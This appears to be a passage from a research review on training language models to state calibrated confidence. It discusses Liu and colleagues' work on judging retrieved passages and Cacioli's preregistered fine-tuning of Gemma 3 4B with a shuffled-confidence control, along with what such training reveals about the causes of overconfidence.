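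Liu and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that judging passages matters. The trained models got better at judging them, by about 10% for the two ordinary models and 5% for the two reasoning models. Training on the same answers and confidence scores without the written reasoning brought no improvement on average, as it helped the ordinary models but made the reasoning models worse.

However, the control model, trained without the reasoning, loses both the judgments about passages and the chance to work through the question before answering, which may matter especially for reasoning models. A closer control would keep the reasoning but omit the judgments. Liu and colleagues say their results don't establish that better judgment is the only cause of the gains.

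The training also leaves out an important case, in which the model sees only a false passage. Its false passages always appear next to a good one, so the model can detect a conflict. If a search returns a single passage saying that Lincoln was born in 1822, no second passage contradicts it. The rules would then help only if the model compared the passage with its own knowledge.

### A control with shuffled confidence scores

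In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (April 2026) used a control that separates learning *when* to state low confidence from learning to state it more often. The study tested Gemma 3 4B on trivia questions without added context, so it did not directly measure the effect of passages, but the same method could be used to study them.

Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers, although only 57.2% were right. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, barely better than chance.

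To create training targets, Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and counted how many were correct. Ten correct answers gave a target of 95% confidence, none gave 5%, and other counts fell in between. Cacioli calls this self-consistency, but it measures agreement with the reference answers, not agreement between samples. A model that gives the same wrong date ten times therefore gets a target of 5%. Training on these targets can teach a model to doubt firmly learned errors that semantic entropy misses.

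#### The planned test failed

Cacioli registered the method and the success criteria in advance. The plan was to train the model only on questions where its most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching it wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions, most with a target of 95%.

After training, AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy to 49.6%. This probably happened because the filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples, so the model could fit the training data by almost always outputting 95% confidence. The registered criteria required stopping the project after this result.

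#### The unplanned test succeeded

Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, including 893 where the most common answer was wrong. AUROC on the 1,000 test questions rose to 0.774, higher than the 0.701 for the entropy of the original model's first answer token.

As a control, Cacioli trained another copy of the model on the same questions and answers but shuffled the confidence targets between questions, so both copies saw the same mix of high and low numbers. If learning to say "5%" more often were enough, the shuffled version should have improved too. Its AUROC was 0.501, so the improvement depended on which numbers went with which questions.

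The trained model's stated confidence was 5% for about half of its answers and 95% for nearly all the rest, rather than varying along a graded scale. The 95% answers were right 77.1% of the time and the 5% answers 22.3% of the time, which implies a calibration error of about 0.18. The stated confidence usefully separated more accurate answers from less accurate ones, but it was too high for the 95% group and too low for the 5% group.

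Accuracy also fell by 7.5 points, so training changed the answers as well as the confidence in them. The ranking could have improved partly because the new answers are easier to classify. The shuffled control makes it unlikely that fine-tuning alone caused this, but a better test would keep the original answers fixed and train only the confidence that follows them.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that wasn't part of the training, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%. The control is weak here because the scoring program could parse only 66 of the shuffled model's 498 responses. The real and shuffled versions also wrote their answers in different formats, which could explain some of the gap.

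Registering the plan matters because researchers who try several versions of a method will sometimes get a good result by luck. Cacioli changed the method after seeing it fail and reused the same test questions, so the second result still needs to be tested in a new study. The filter had an obvious flaw, which is a good reason to expect the result to hold, but the result comes from one small model and one training run.

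### What training can reveal about causes

Fine-tuning can improve a model's calibration when it is given passages without reducing the passages' effect on its confidence. Suppose a model's average confidence in its wrong answers is 60% without a passage and 80% with an irrelevant one. If fine-tuning lowers these figures to 40% and 60%, the model is better calibrated, but the passage still adds 20 points. If it instead lowers only the second figure, to 60%, it removes the passage's effect.

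To tell these cases apart, a study would have to measure confidence on the same questions with and without the passage, both before and after fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues' main results cover only prompts with passages, and Cacioli used only prompts without them. Joren and colleagues tested Mistral with and without passages before fine-tuning, but tested the fine-tuned versions only with passages. They also counted abstentions instead of measuring confidence.

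Even if training removed a passage's effect on confidence, this wouldn't show what had caused the effect. The model might have learned to compensate, for instance by stating lower confidence whenever passages conflict, while whatever originally raised its confidence still operates. A failed attempt also doesn't show that a model can't learn to recognize missing information. Cacioli's first attempt failed because of the choice of examples, and Joren and colleagues' attempt may have failed for the same reason.

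Training gives better evidence about what information a model has. Before Cacioli trained Gemma, a simple classifier applied to its internal activations could separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of up to 0.837, compared with 0.554 for its stated confidence. Training on two thousand examples closed much of that gap on new questions. At least on questions without added context, the model's stated confidence seems to have been uninformative mostly because it failed to express what the activations already contained.
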